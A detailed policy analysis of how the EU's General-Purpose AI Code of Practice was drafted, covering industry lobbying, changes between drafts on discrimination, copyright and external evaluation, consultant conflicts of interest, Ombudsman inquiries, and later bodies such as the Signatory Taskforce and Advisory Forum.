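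It matters whether providers could still get changes after reading the text. The last-minute removals that the MEPs complained of could have been a response to providers' objections if providers had read a version that still contained the removed passages. Otherwise, providers only had advance notice. Frank's slides on the closing Plenary describe the measures on third-party datasets as "to be re-considered", which suggests that parts of the Code may still have been open on 3 July, although this could also be loose note-taking. None of these accounts establishes whether providers received the text before or after the removals.

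### The closing Plenary and the response to it

The Plenary met online for the last time on 3 July. For transparency and copyright, Frank's slides list the main points of stakeholder feedback and what the Chairs had done about them. For instance, providers would no longer have to use the Code's standard documentation form if they recorded the same information elsewhere. Participants had no such overview in earlier rounds. The overview did not show who had asked for each change, although the slides on the AI Office's separate guidelines separated providers' views from those of copyright holders.

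The most controversial change was the deletion of provisions requiring companies to publish some of their safety documentation. According to the letter of 4 July, the presenters said that these provisions had no legal basis in the AI Act. The signatories disagreed, citing the Act's purpose and its rules on proportionality. They suggested that companies could at least provide the documents on request, which would take little extra work because they had to prepare them for the AI Office anyway.

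The signatories objected to the content, but the timing of their objection also shows a problem with the procedure. They learned of an important deletion a week before publication, when they could object only by open letter. Their legal argument may have been wrong, but with a complete fourth draft and even a short comment period, the Chairs could have answered it in writing.

### Verdicts in July 2025

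When the Code came out on 10 July, Virkkunen invited model providers to sign it, describing it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Critics of the provider workshops would probably have said that this was true only of the providers.

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the AI Act, viewed the code favourably overall. In MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025), they call it a "compromise that retains core protections". According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they acknowledged considerable pressure from lobbying and geopolitics but thought the result balanced the concerns of industry and civil society.

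Both men had also joined Axel Voss and two other MEPs in the letter about providers' access to the final draft. Accepting a compromise is consistent with objecting to how it was completed. Benifei told Andrews that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not following the Code.

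Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade association, said the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and that its rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse for companies. He also complained that companies were "left in the dark" with too little time to prepare. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable.

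On 30 July, a creators' coalition that included the European Federation of Journalists said that months of negotiations had failed to address the sector's core concerns and had favoured the major AI providers. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV said that the Commission had "finally caved in to the big tech companies".

The Commission defended the process in its 18 August letter to the French Senate. It called the Code a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders and said the independent experts had carefully analysed everyone's comments. It did not address the committee's concern about participants who had left.

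Chatham House gave one of the more favourable outside assessments. In a commentary published on 6 August, it acknowledged the complaints about privileged access for US companies but still described the process as transparent and inclusive, and thought other governments could learn from its successes and mistakes. It recommended that the AI Office and the people who designed the Code publish a report on how they had done it, including which meetings should be open or closed and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies.

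## What changed in the text, and whose requests it matched

Critics of the provider workshops argued that companies' better access to the Chairs produced a weaker Code. Corporate Europe Observatory supported this by comparing the second draft with the third, the latest version when it published its investigation in April 2025. The changes from the first draft to the final text were more mixed. The Chairs removed discrimination from the list of risks that every provider of a very advanced model must assess. They also expanded, then narrowed, and apparently finally dropped a duty to check third-party datasets. But the rules on copyright-infringing output were at least as firm in the final text as in the first draft, and the Chairs kept outside evaluation of models despite companies' objections.

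### Discrimination and other fundamental rights

Providers of models with systemic risk have to identify those risks before testing for them. In every version of the Code, the Chairs listed a few risks that signatories always had to treat as systemic. Signatories had more freedom to decide which other risks were serious enough to count.

Discrimination was one of six risks on the short list in the European Commission's first draft and one of five in its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The third draft's short list had four risks and omitted discrimination.

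| Version | Discrimination | Other fundamental rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | On the short list, as "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" | Signatories "may identify further systemic risks", such as large-scale privacy infringements |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the short list, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Signatories "commit to considering" privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse images |
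| Third draft, March 2025 | Off the short list; "risk to non-discrimination" is one of the other risks "for potential consideration" | Also "for potential consideration" |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not on the short list | Signatories must draw up a list of possible risks from categories that include fundamental rights |

The first draft already separated mandatory risks from optional ones, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates this split to the second draft. The second draft was firmer about risks outside the mandatory list, because it required signatories to consider them. In that draft, the Chairs also narrowed the entry on discrimination by excluding deliberate misuse of a model.

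In confidential papers for national governments, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional risks. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made that change. The published account of the papers gives no exact dates, but the companies were objecting to measures in the second draft, so they presumably wrote after it was published on 19 December 2024 and before the third draft appeared.

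The Chairs explained in a note in the European Commission's third draft that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on AI systems and EU data protection law.

The AI Act offers some support for this. It defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and even a small, outdated model can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. A capable model can also spread a bias further than a weak one, because more companies build products on it. The Chairs had made this point in the second draft, warning of discriminatory patterns passing into "many downstream systems". They had put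 discrimination on the short list twice under the same legal definition, so they evidently did not think at first that the Act ruled it out.

The Chairs also changed more than Google and Microsoft are known to have requested. In the second draft, the entry on manipulation mentioned election interference and democratic values. In the third, the Chairs rewrote it around techniques that distort people's decisions, moved "risk to democratic processes" to the optional risks, and expanded the descriptions of the remaining four risks. These changes look more like a general decision to concentrate on a few dangers of advanced models than a single concession on discrimination, although companies might have argued for the narrower focus too.

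After the third draft, civil society organisations and MEPs asked for the assessment of risks to fundamental rights to become mandatory again, and the final Code partly met their request. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which says the drafters "seesawed" on systemic risk, lists the same four named risks in the final Code: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. But signatories must also compile a list of possible risks from broader categories, including fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Under the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they must tell the AI Office how they looked for these risks.

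Under the final Code, a company whose model other firms use to screen job applicants has to consider whether the model poses a systemic risk to fundamental rights and tell the AI Office how it did so. It can conclude that there is no such risk and leave it out of its assessment, but it must always assess the risk of cyberattacks. It must also define measurable danger levels for the four named risks. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

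Child-protection groups were less successful. AI-generated child sexual abuse material was never on the short list of risks, so nobody had to lobby for its removal. The Chairs put it among the risks outside that list in both the second and third drafts, and it is not one of the four named risks in the final Code.

### Copyright checks and infringing output

The Chairs dealt separately with copyright problems in a model's training data and in its output. A provider may train on a dataset that someone else collected without respecting copyright, and a finished model may reproduce protected works. One cause of such reproduction is overfitting, when a model learns its training examples so closely that it can repeat them.

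| Version | Datasets from third parties | Infringing output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | "Reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset | "Reasonable" measures to reduce the risk |
| Second draft | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to get assurances about copyright and judge their plausibility; without them, a check of random samples | "Best efforts" to prevent overfitting, and terms of use that prohibit infringing uses |
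| Third draft | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether web crawlers had obeyed robots.txt | "Reasonable efforts" against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement; the same prohibition, except for open-source models |
| Final Code | Apparently no separate check | Technical safeguards, and terms of service that prohibit unauthorised use |

On datasets, the change in what signatories had to find out mattered more than the shift from due diligence to reasonable efforts that Corporate Europe Observatory described. The duty had been limited to what was reasonable since the first draft.

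LibGen illustrates the difference between the second and third drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory describes it as a database of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. Under the second draft, a signatory that downloaded such a collection without assurances about its legality would have had to check its description and random samples, and would probably have found unlicensed recent novels. Under the third draft, it only had to make reasonable efforts to learn whether material scraped from the web had been gathered by crawlers that obeyed robots.txt. Copyright law still applied to the company, but this check was unlikely to reveal that books came from a pirate library.

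In their papers, Google and Microsoft criticized two copyright measures in the second draft: the dataset checks and a promise to make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to protected works. They said they would have to "demonstrate proof of compliance", which would "reverse the burden of proof". This was an exaggeration, since the draft did not require them to check every work and a voluntary code cannot change who has to prove what in court. The companies may have had the more practical concern that a written record of doubtful datasets could help someone suing them.

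They got a much lighter dataset check in March and apparently none in July. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists duties on crawling, opt-outs, piracy websites, output and complaints, but none on third-party datasets. This fits the slides from the closing Plenary, which described the measure as "to be re-considered".

The third draft kept the prohibition on infringing uses for all models except open-source ones. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that a requirement to make reasonable efforts had replaced the prohibition, but the European Commission's text of the draft contains both, because the Chairs had merged two measures into one. The draft did weaken the duty to limit memorisation, from "best" to "reasonable" efforts, and applied it only where a model repeatedly produced infringing output.

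The final text reversed some of this softening. The law firm Freshfields compared it with the third draft, published in March, and found that firmer commitments had replaced "best efforts" throughout the copyright chapter. Rightsholders who had objected to the March draft got more of what they wanted on model output than on datasets.

Rightsholders had also gained a stronger commitment on complaints. In the first draft, the Chairs only encouraged signatories to let rightsholders submit them. The second draft made this a commitment for all but small companies, and the third had no exemption for size. The Swedish rights group Rättighetsalliansen still objected, in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025), that the draft restricted complaints. The third draft did let signatories reject repetitive or unfounded complaints. It also required complaints to concern breaches of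 the Code, while the second draft had allowed them about any unauthorised use of a work for training.

### A change that civil society requested

One of the clearest successes for a civil society organisation made the Code less demanding for companies. In the first draft, the Chairs encouraged model providers to sell access to a model only if the customer promised to prevent repeated output that closely resembled protected works. COMMUNIA (2024) objected on 4 December that passing this duty on to downstream providers had no legal basis and could interfere with legitimate uses, such as those that copyright law allows without permission.

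The second draft, published 15 days later, dropped the idea. COMMUNIA was still not satisfied with the draft as a whole, calling it "better, but not there yet" in the title of *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

It also got what it wanted on the Commission's list of alleged piracy sites, which the second draft replaced with a reference to lists from public authorities. Under the third draft, signatories had to make reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites, but only those that European courts or authorities had recognised as such. Rättighetsalliansen protested that AI companies could scrape all the others.

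COMMUNIA's success on these points was a loss for some rightsholders and probably pleased AI companies, so a lighter duty in a later draft is poor evidence that the Chairs listened only to industry.

### Outside evaluation before release

The companies got less of what they wanted on external evaluation. In the first draft, signatories were to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Chairs left open who counted as an expert and how much testing was enough, and asked participants when outside assessment might be counterproductive or unnecessary.

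A note in the European Commission's second draft summarised the answers, which makes it easier than usual to see who asked for what. Some participants wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted external assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular objected to strict mandates. They said external evaluation was still an immature field and some assessments would be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared a de facto approval regime, in which they would need an assessor's consent to release a model. Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory testing before release.

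The Chairs settled on a compromise that met several of the providers' objections. Signatories would need outside assessors in only two situations:

- They could not show that a model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- They lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk themselves.

If they could not find a qualified assessor, they could rely on their own tests and explain why. They could also disagree with an assessor's conclusions.

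The European Commission's third draft, which followed the January workshops with providers, made the central requirement stricter. If these meetings had reliably weakened measures that companies disliked, it should have become softer still. Outsiders would have to assess every systemic risk that the signatory had identified, unless the model was similarly safe to one already on the market or safely derived from one. A model with a new ability to carry out cyberattacks would therefore have needed outside tests for manipulation and biological weapons too. A company that found no suitable assessor would have had to count this as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable.

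Providers also got concessions in that draft. The duty would start on 2 November 2025, three months after the legal obligations began, to give providers time to find assessors. Providers could turn down an assessor who would not protect confidential information. A lack of in-house expertise no longer triggered the duty by itself.

The final Code still provides for outside evaluation. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report stating what access external evaluators had and whether their findings influenced the decision to release it. The signatory must also attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

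After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Where available, this access must also cover the model's chains of thought (the written steps it produces while working on an answer). Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

The Code became somewhat less favorable to evaluators between the third draft in March and the final text in July. A company can now hold back evaluators' findings for 30 business days, about six weeks, instead of 30 calendar days. It also no longer has to provide access after release for models that are similarly safe to an existing one. But outside scrutiny is still binding, which matches the requests of participants who wanted it more closely than those of the companies that had opposed strict mandates. Google, Microsoft,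 Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are on the European Commission's list of signatories, but Meta is not.

Someone at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The dataset check, which companies fought harder, also fared worse. This is consistent with lobbying having worked, but two measures are far too few to establish a pattern.

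### Several causes for the same change

On almost every disputed measure, some participants wanted a stricter text and others a lighter one, so whatever the Chairs did was likely to match somebody's request. Campaign groups and companies can each find changes that the other side asked for. Brando Benifei's statement that MEPs had secured provisions on fundamental rights has the same weakness as the claim about Google and Microsoft. In both cases a change followed a request, but that does not establish why the Chairs made the change.

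The Chairs may have found a legal argument convincing regardless of who made it. For example, Google and Microsoft opposed the promise of lawful access in the second draft, but COMMUNIA also wanted it deleted, on legal grounds. In the third draft, the Chairs replaced it with narrower duties for web crawling, such as not bypassing paywalls. Depending on which of these responses someone had read, the change could look like a concession to two large companies or a win for a small non-profit.

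Some changes may also have come from the AI Office, which gave the Chairs legal advice. In the second draft, it inserted a box about the list of systemic risks, explaining that the legal definition had to mean the same for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code, and that the list might therefore belong in official guidelines. The AI Office thus had its own reason to keep the list close to the definition. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) page, the Chairs responsible for that chapter wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which measures these had affected.

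National governments received the Google and Microsoft papers and had their own contact with the Chairs. If a government passed on the companies' view on discrimination, the companies influenced the text outside the provider workshops.

The American government was also pressing the EU. In February 2025, while the Chairs were writing the third draft, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill" AI, and the White House threatened tariffs in response to taxes or fines on American technology companies. At the same summit, Commissioner Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. The US mission's letter to the Commission, which the press reported at the end of April, came too late to explain why the Chairs dropped discrimination from the short list in March. It could have affected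 the final text, although that text became firmer on fundamental rights and infringing output after the letter.

Finally, providers could refuse to sign the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies only "enough to get them to sign". Meta and Google had expressed doubts outside the workshops about signing, but the workshops may still have helped companies explain which measures mattered most to them.

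The best evidence that providers changed the text concerns a less prominent measure, where the Chairs themselves linked the change to providers' complaints. The second draft required providers to review at least every six months whether their safety policies were adequate, and to check six months after a release whether they had followed them. In the third draft, the Chairs wrote that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" thought this meant too much paperwork. They dropped the post-release check and reduced the regular review to once every 12 months, or sooner after a major change.

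Even this does not show that the workshops caused the change, because the complaint about paperwork would have been easy to make in a survey.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

Showing that the workshops mattered would require evidence that the Chairs would have written something else if providers had used only the channels open to everyone. The third draft is the best place to look, because the Chairs made several disputed changes within a few weeks. The following records would help test this for the change on discrimination, and similar records would help for the change on dataset checks.

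| Evidence | Result that would point to the workshops | Result that would point to another cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed minutes of the January workshops | Providers made an argument there that the Chairs later used and had not heard elsewhere | Nobody discussed discrimination |
| Survey responses, sorted by type of participant | Few respondents asked for the change, or only in general terms | Academics or other participants had already made the same legal argument |
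| Dated working versions of the third draft | The Chairs changed the list soon after the workshops | They had changed it before the workshops, or did so only after meeting governments |
| Legal advice from the AI Office | The AI Office saw no problem with keeping discrimination on the list | It advised the Chairs before the workshops to remove it |
| Comments from national governments | No government raised the subject | A government repeated the wording of Google and Microsoft |
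| Messages about companies' willingness to sign | Companies named discrimination as an obstacle only in the workshops | They had already told the Commission the same thing |

No single record would settle whether companies persuaded the Chairs. For instance, if the Chairs changed the list three days after a workshop, they could still have been following legal advice that arrived the same week. Interviews with the Chairs would help, but people do not always know which of several similar arguments persuaded them, and the Chairs, as independent experts, have a reason to deny that companies influenced them.

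A broader test would cover every request that providers made in the surveys, including those that failed. Suppose, for illustration, that they made 100 requests and repeated 40 of them in the workshops. If the Chairs accepted 30 of those 40 but only 20 of the other 60, the success rates would be 75% and 33%. A gap of that size would be much stronger evidence than one matching sentence. But companies would probably have used their limited time with the Chairs for the requests they cared about most, and may have prepared better arguments for them. A fair comparison would match requests of similar importance and quality, and check how often the Chairs accepted comparable requests from participants who had no workshops.

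## Complaints, disclosures and later procedures, June 2025 to December 2026

The written comments would be among the best evidence of who persuaded the Chairs, but the Chairs may not always have worked from the originals. The Commission had hired outside consultants to support the drafting, and insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised participants' comments. In June 2025, two campaign groups filed a formal complaint about the consultants' ties to model providers. Six months later, a researcher asked the Commission for the comments and for records of the consultants' work.

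### The consultants and their clients

The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS (Centre for European Policy Studies) got the work under a 2022 framework contract, a general agreement that lets the Commission order specific work later. They handled comments and prepared meetings, and reportedly also managed external communications.

The press had reported that Wavestone advised companies on the AI Act but had no clients that provided general-purpose AI models. The table lists the ties that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found.

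| Contractor | Ties to model providers |
| --- | --- |
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, and it won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and is a partner of Amazon's cloud business. |
| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture calls itself "a key partner" to companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. |
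| CEPS | Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Membership costs €15,000 to €30,000 a year. |

These ties differ in kind. Wavestone was helping other companies adopt Copilot, so its paying clients may have been French businesses, and the earlier claim about its clients could have been literally true. It still had an interest in the spread of Microsoft's AI. Intellera was linked through its new owner. CEPS received membership fees, which would total €75,000 to €150,000 a year for the five companies. In return, members got access to its task forces on EU policy and a say in its research priorities.

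It is unclear whether these interests would have made the Code stricter or lighter. A consultancy that sells advice on complying with the AI Act may get more work from a demanding Code than from a light one. But it also has good reason not to annoy Microsoft or Google, and the campaigners doubted that such firms would advise the Commission to do anything that hurt their clients.

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how the institutions spend money, the Commission should reject a contractor if a conflicting interest "can affect or risk the capacity to perform the contract" independently, impartially and objectively. The framework contract also required contractors to prevent conflicts of interest, and the Commission asked bidders for the AI Office work whether they had any.

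Because the rule is about performing a particular contract, the consultant's tasks matter. A consultant who sends out meeting links has little opportunity to favour anyone, but one who summarises comments has more. Suppose a rightsholder took 300 words to explain why robots.txt does not protect works on other people's websites, and a summary reduced this to "some rightsholders want additional opt-out tools". The summary would be accurate, but a Chair who read nothing else would miss the argument. Nobody quoted in the investigation claimed to have seen a slanted summary, and it is unclear how far the Chairs relied on summaries.

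Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, has co-written a study of conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament. He told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion to hire consultants and that having ties "does not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". He thought these ties could still compromise the contractors' work, and that the arrangement, while "not illegal", might be politically or democratically problematic. For him, the important questions were whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself that there was no conflict.

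Wavestone did not answer the investigators' question about conflicts of interest. It also declined to describe its tasks, citing "a right to privacy with regard to our customers", which is an odd defence when the customer is a public authority and the work is helping to prepare rules.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates maladministration in the EU institutions and can make recommendations, but cannot cancel a contract. The two groups said the Commission had not responded to follow-up questions about their findings, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

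As Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in digital policy, particularly rules on general-purpose AI. They wrote that if a consultancy has a vested commercial interest, "the Commission should reject the contract". The Commission's tender documents required contractors to have no conflicting interests that might harm their performance. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had already warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market they were advising on.

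The groups read the rule as disqualifying any firm with a commercial interest in the subject, whereas Demmke would first have asked what the firm had declared and how the Commission had assessed it. Under the Financial Regulation, a risk to a contractor's impartiality is enough, even without proof that it acted with bias. But if partnering with a large technology company disqualified a consultancy, the Commission would have had few big firms to choose from.

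The outcome of the complaint is unclear. In spring 2026, Anjinho told a European Parliament committee about three ongoing AI inquiries, none of them about the contractors, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. By then, she might have declined to open an inquiry, or opened and closed one.

If she did decline, that would be weak evidence that the campaigners were wrong, since her office received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025 and opened 492 inquiries, about one for every seven complaints. She has been willing to look into conflicts of interest in AI policy, and in September 2026 she opened an inquiry into the appointment of the Commission's AI envoy, which Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* describes as "riddled with" potential conflicts.

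Even a successful complaint would probably have come too late to affect the drafting. The groups filed theirs 36 days before the Commission published the Code, and the Ombudsman's inquiries usually take much longer. Two of her other AI inquiries lasted many months. Both are also relevant to how much outsiders can do about such rules once drafting has begun or ended.

### Energy data and technical standards

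In one of these inquiries, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to bring a provision of the finished Code into line with the AI Act. The Act requires model providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but the Code appears to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

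Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption for missing energy data violated the Act and made its transparency rules unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). Ombudswoman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and to explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

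The Commission's position has some logic, because independent experts wrote the Code and companies signed that text, so an official who later changed a paragraph would be altering what the companies had agreed to. But it left other stakeholders with no way to get a single clause changed after publication. During the drafting, participants could ask the Chairs to delete an exemption. Once the Code was published, the Chairs had finished their work, and in the Commission's view the only remaining choice was to accept or reject all three chapters. The Commission seems unlikely to reject the whole Code over energy data.

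The inquiry ended on 8 October 2026, almost eight months after it began. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to pursue the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Lagodinsky's objection received official attention, but her encouragement did not amend the Code.

The other inquiry was about the harmonised standards that industry and other experts are developing for AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC did not publish their AI committee's minutes, its members or the interests those members represented, and that large technology companies prevailed. The Commission replied that minutes and participant lists circulated among the committee's members, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication. It also said that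 an exceptionally high number of civil society experts took part.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*. She wrote that the Commission's claim not to be responsible for the process was difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She asked how many committee members came from industry, civil society and other groups, and whether the Commission could apply its rules for expert groups to the standards bodies. Fourteen months later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission for greater transparency in this area.

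The parallels with the Code are close, since participants in its drafting had also asked for a full list of names and for minutes. But the Ombudsman's reasoning on standards would not automatically apply to the Code, because she relied on court rulings that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. No court has said this about the Code. However, the Commission itself organised the drafting, so it could hardly have argued that somebody else was responsible.

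### A researcher's request for the records

On 5 December 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for documents about the drafting. He was studying which civil society actors had taken part and how they had contributed. He requested lists of participants, survey results, a presentation on how the AI Office had selected applicants, records of Intellera's and Wavestone's tasks, and the consultation submissions on systemic risk.

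EU law gives the public a right of access to the institutions' documents, and the institutions should normally answer a request within 15 working days. The Commission extended the deadline for Carvalho's request by another 15 working days, to 29 January 2026, and then missed it. On 10 February, it proposed a "fair solution", the rules' term for a compromise on requests that cover a very large number of documents. Under the proposal, Carvalho would explain his purpose and limit his request to 15 documents.

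The Commission also told him what kinds of documents it held. The figures below are the approximate numbers in Carvalho's reply.

| Documents | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| Lists of participants (organisations, and all participants) | 2 |
| Minutes of workshops | 5 |
| Presentation on applications and selection | 1 |
| Progress reports, final report and contract | 8 |
| Feedback forms on the three drafts | 998 |
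| Submissions to the summer 2024 consultation | 427 |

The inventory showed that the Commission had a list of all participants, like the one Nicole Pfister Fetz had asked for, and the promised workshop minutes. It listed five sets of minutes without identifying the workshops they covered. Five would be enough for the four rounds of provider workshops and one other meeting, perhaps the civil society workshop.

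A limit of 15 documents would have restricted some kinds of research much more than others. The first four rows of the table add up to 16 documents, so someone studying how the process worked could have had nearly all of them. Finding out whose arguments the Chairs followed would have required the feedback forms, and 15 of those would be 1.5% of the total, far too few to compare companies with civil society.

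Carvalho objected that the limit had no basis in EU legislation or case law, and that the Commission had released more than 15 documents in other cases. He offered instead to let the Commission leave out comments on transparency and copyright, take longer than 15 working days, and omit the lists of participants as long as it sent the minutes.

The workload was a real problem for the Commission, because officials would have had to check hundreds of forms for personal data and business secrets, and might have had to consult the companies and organisations that wrote them. Participants had also answered the surveys on the understanding that their responses would be confidential. But the Commission could have avoided some of this work by asking respondents in 2024 whether they agreed to publication, and then publishing the forms of those who did.

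After Carvalho's reply, the Commission answered in three messages with 6, 2 and 9 attachments. Some of the 17 files were probably cover letters. Unless the Commission combined many forms into single files, it released at most a small part of the written comments. If the attachments included the workshop minutes, they arrived at least ten months after the last comment period.

### The Signatory Taskforce

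In early 2026, providers that had signed the Code got a new forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Joining is optional, but Werner reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (2026) that most signatories have joined. The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code.

The Taskforce's members discuss how to apply the Code's commitments, as well as new research and technical developments that affect compliance. They cannot amend the Code. They can comment on draft guidance, but this does not replace the AI Office's public consultations. The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more, including at members' request. By 17 July 2026, the Taskforce had met four times.

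CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July meeting covered, among other subjects, "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety policies. Under such a clause, a provider might go ahead with a more capable model on the grounds that a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one, so its own would add little danger. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

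If "exceptional" covers any release by a careless rival, signatories could routinely use the clause as an excuse in a fast-moving market. Although they compete with one another, they share an interest in keeping that option open. An independent safety researcher would be more likely to argue for a narrow reading, but in the Taskforce the AI Office has to make that argument.

The same meeting discussed a copyright measure that requires signatories to help rightsholders find out about their web crawlers, how the crawlers respond to robots.txt and what else the companies do to respect opt-outs. Rightsholders will use this information, so a photographers' association, for example, could tell the AI Office whether a company's explanation was clear enough to act on, but it has no seat in the Taskforce.

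A forum only for signatories is easier to justify than the provider-only workshops during the drafting, because the text is now fixed and companies that have promised to follow it need to know how the regulator interprets it. A common interpretation also makes it harder for one company to get away with a weaker version. The forum also excludes model providers that did not sign, including Meta.

However, the AI Office can now enforce the Act against the companies it meets in the Taskforce. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Taskforce member can learn how the AI Office interprets a measure before receiving such a request, and can try to change that interpretation. A civil society organisation that thinks the interpretation is too lenient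 may learn of it only from a summary.

The AI Office has published the Taskforce's rules and membership, and has promised to register meetings and publish high-level summaries of them, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's account of the July meeting lists the topics and gives the AI Office's views, but does not identify which companies argued for what. Most participants in the drafting still received less information than this from the provider workshops.

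### A seat for outsiders

The Taskforce may seek views from third parties when it chooses, but they have no right to attend. The closest they have to a permanent seat is the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. According to the European Commission, the Forum's 174 members come from civil society, academia and industry, including small companies. They serve for two years and can form thematic subgroups.

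| | Signatory Taskforce | Advisory Forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can join | Signatories of the Code | Applicants selected from different groups, and several permanent member bodies |
| Subject | How to apply the Code | The whole AI Act |
| Role | Exchange of views with the AI Office, input on guidance | Opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board |
| Companies present | Yes | Yes |
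| Civil society present | Only if invited to give its views | Yes |

The Forum has some advantages over the Plenary that discussed the Code. Its members elect their own co-chairs, adopt their own rules of procedure and can hear what other groups think. But only about a quarter of its more than 700 applicants won places, while the AI Office had let almost everyone who applied into the Plenary. The Forum also has to cover prohibited uses of AI, high-risk systems and standards, which leaves less time for the details of the Code.

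The Forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the AI Office had still not announced the members. Thirty organisations, including Article 19 and BEUC, and five individuals protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency surrounding the establishment*, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law coordinated. They wrote that the AI Office had not given them enough information despite several requests, and described the Forum as the Act's only formal mechanism for gathering advice from different kinds of stakeholders.

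Their argument was partly about resources. Without the Forum, they wrote, contributing effectively often required established networks and proximity to Brussels, which many groups working with affected communities did not have. These groups also needed predictable dates to plan staff time and find funding. Because the Forum was delayed, signatories had a regular channel to the AI Office for several months in 2026 while civil society relied on occasional consultations.

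The Forum has since been set up, but it is too early to say whether its advice influences how the AI Office interprets the Code. It gives opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, so its members may have to wait to be asked about a subject that the Taskforce has already discussed.

### The code on AI-generated content

The Commission organised the drafting of a second code under the AI Act more openly. This code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, such as a visible notice on a deepfake or a hidden signal that lets software recognise a synthetic image. The Commission published minutes and a list of participants, whereas people had tried and failed to get equivalent records during the drafting of the general-purpose Code. The first workshops were also joint, though the Commission may have met companies separately later.

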